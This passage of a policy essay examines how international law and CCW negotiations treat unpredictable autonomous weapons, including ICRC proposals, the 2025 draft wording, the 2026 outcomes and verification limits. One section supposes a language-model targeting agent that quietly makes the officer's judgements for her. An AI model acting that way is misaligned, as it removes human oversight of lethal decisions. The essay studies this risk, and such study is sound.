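Since 2021 the ICRC has called on states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It bases this on the law of war's existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with a weapon whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires. An attacker who can't anticipate what a weapon will do usually can't limit its effects either, so using it would be indiscriminate.

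An attacker can sometimes limit a weapon's effects without foreseeing them in detail. The users of a drone with two small missiles may not know which vehicle it will hit in a closed stretch of desert, but they can still confine the damage to that area. The argument therefore doesn't rule out every unpredictable weapon, and whether it rules out a particular one depends on where people use it.

An explainability requirement is harder to derive from the ban on indiscriminate attacks than a predictability requirement. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) ties both to the ban, but a weapon that reliably hit only warships would not be indiscriminate just because nobody could explain how it recognised them. Explanations could still help testers and investigators check whether the weapon was as reliable as it seemed.

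The ICRC also wants two rules that don't depend on how predictable a weapon is. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire them.

The other would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. An army may use a civilian bus to carry troops in the morning and return it to civilian use by the afternoon, so a weapon that recognises the bus perfectly could still attack it while it is carrying civilians. This rule is much easier to apply than a test of predictability, since people can check a list of permitted targets without studying the policy.

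### The wording at the United Nations

States have discussed these ideas for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts certain weapons. From 2024 to 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a draft of what a future agreement might contain. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) gives the provisional wording as of 18 December.

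| Subject | Wording in December 2025 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing effects | Use is prohibited "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law of war requires | Prohibition |
| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that use and effects are lawful | Stated as a need |
| The users' knowledge | Effects "can be adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use" | States "should" ensure it |
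| Learning in use | Mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention" | States "should" ensure it |
| Explanation | "Understandable human-machine interfaces" | States "should" provide them |

Only the first of these is a ban, and it concerns a weapon's effects. A deep RL weapon whose decisions nobody could explain would comply if its users could anticipate and limit the damage. The provision on learning mentions real-time machine learning but protects only the mission parameters from change. A weapon could apparently keep learning how to attack, as long as it didn't change what, where or when people had told it to attack.

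The words "predictable" and "explainable" do not appear in the December text. According to the ICRC's working paper, the July 2026 draft required a weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. States then argued over the words. In a United Nations transcript, one delegation objects that such terms have separate technical meanings and says that a weapon needs to be only "sufficiently or adequately" predictable and explainable to inform human judgement. In another United Nations transcript, a speaker explains a revision that removed "adequate" as ambiguous and required a weapon's effects, as well as its operation, to be predictable.

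An unqualified requirement of predictability might forbid every weapon that ever misses, but adding a qualifier lets each government decide how much predictability is adequate.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a transcript of a meeting later that month, at which the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said in his summary that the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report didn't reflect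 all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The consensus was weak. A 2026 EJIL: Talk! commentary on the report, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record hours before the adoption that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct human control. A government that interprets the text this way can accept all of it without changing any of its weapons.

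### What the Review Conference decided

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference. It opened with a dispute over the rights of observers, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes Russia as holding up the talks.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference ended on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument, and states will decide only after the drafting whether to make it binding. No new ban on unpredictable weapons is therefore in force, although the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks still applies.

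The CCW works by consensus, so a few of its 128 members can block the rest. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. In September, Russia had said that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Türkiye, too, has consistently opposed using the expert group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

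China and Britain were less definite at the September meeting. China supported developing rules for new technologies and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. Britain wanted a mandate with broad support but didn't say whether the result should be binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol.

Stop Killer Robots gives its count of the supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST makes the weaker claim that the same 98 support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Even so, they far outnumber the states that openly oppose one. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

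### The case against a ban

Opponents of a ban worry about losing a military advantage. If one side refuses every action it can't understand and its enemy doesn't, the enemy may react faster and find plans that no officer would have considered. A treaty would reduce this problem only if the enemy joined it and complied.

This objection is strongest for systems that must act very quickly, such as missile defence. But many of those would pass a test based on effects, because they fire at a narrow class of objects in places their users can choose. The test would most restrict software that plans campaigns. The advantage of such software is largely unproven, so it is unclear how much an army would lose by refusing it.

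Opponents also argue that autonomous weapons could protect civilians. Russia told the September meeting that these weapons could significantly reduce harm, and Hua's argument about overrides leads to a similar conclusion. But claiming that a weapon will spare civilians means predicting its effects. A ban on unforeseeable effects wouldn't apply if good evidence supported that prediction, and without such evidence opponents can only hope for the benefit.

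A ban could still lead to more deaths in some cases. Suppose an army's present weapon kills 200 civilians over 100 attacks. A deep RL weapon would kill none in 99 of those attacks, but in the other it would do something unexpected and kill between ten and 1,000. The new weapon is better if that number is below 200, and nobody knows whether it is. A ban would keep the old weapon in use, which would mean 190 more deaths if the true number were ten and 800 fewer if it were 1,000. It is reasonable to prefer the known harm when the unknown one has no clear upper limit, but people who make that choice should admit that it may be wrong.

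Verification is a more serious difficulty. Inspectors can count missile silos, but two drones that look identical may carry different software, and their owner can replace it overnight. An inspector might not be able to tell from the outside whether engineers wrote a drone's rules for choosing targets or the system learned them through reinforcement learning. Türkiye also said in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

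Governments have a good reason to keep a weapon's policy secret, because an enemy with access to it could search for blind spots, as the researchers who beat KataGo did. Even full access wouldn't show inspectors whether the weapon was legal, because its effects depend on where its owner uses it. Inspectors could more easily check whether a state fields autonomous weapons against people at all, or examine wreckage and records after an attack.

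A rule can still be useful when inspectors can't enforce it. In 1995 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely. But that ban names an injury everyone can recognise, whereas whether a system is unpredictable depends on who is predicting, how much detail they need and how often they may be wrong. A workable rule would have to specify these. It might require the officer who launches a weapon to state which types of object it could hit, within what area, and the highest acceptable chance of hitting anything else. Testers could then compare the officer's statement with the evidence.

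### Keeping language-model agents out of targeting

A ban could instead cover only language-model agents that help decide whom to kill. These agents plan their own steps, search for information and use other software, usually in response to a plain-language instruction. General-purpose agents of this kind are not deep RL systems trained for combat.

The argument for excluding these systems is that they interpret orders and act on their own initiative. If an officer orders an agent to "deal with threats to the bridge", the agent has to decide what counts as a threat, which may include men with shovels on the riverbank. It also chooses which cameras to check, which reports to ignore and when it has enough evidence. By the time it presents three targets for approval, it has made most of the judgements that the officer was supposed to make. She can reject all three, but she can't easily see the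 possibility that the men were repairing a drain.

On this view, an agent could be unfit for targeting even if it rarely made mistakes, because it would displace the officer's judgement. Unreliability is a different reason for refusing. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, notes that the developer Anthropic bars the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers frontier AI not reliable enough for them. That reason could disappear as models improve, and it doesn't rule out using them to advise, as Claude reportedly did in the war with Iran.

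Human staff officers also interpret vague orders and decide which reports their commander sees, though they have to answer for what they leave out. A ban would also be hard to define. For example, an agent that only summarises reports can leave out the only sign that civilians use a target, without recommending anything. A practical ban might let agents handle supplies and translation but forbid them to turn a general aim into a list of people or places to attack.

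### Wargames and plans

Such a ban would cover some decision-support software, unlike the UN draft. The December text defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The chair explained at the September session that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A planner that can't fire anything falls outside the definition, as does a wargame. An offensive cyber agent would be covered only if states agreed to treat its software as a weapon.

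Dwyer mainly wrote about these systems. An army would have to consider his doubt long before an attack, when it decides whether to buy a planning tool, teach its results or reorganise units around them. A defence ministry wouldn't need a treaty to refuse these uses. It could also allow the tool for exploring ideas and require a separate staff, who hadn't seen its results, to prepare their own plan.

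The army that spent ten years learning from a deep RL wargame could comply with every provision in the December text and still go to war without a reserve, because the simulator had favoured early attacks. Its weapons might all be simple, its officers might anticipate the effects of each attack, and a person might approve every target.
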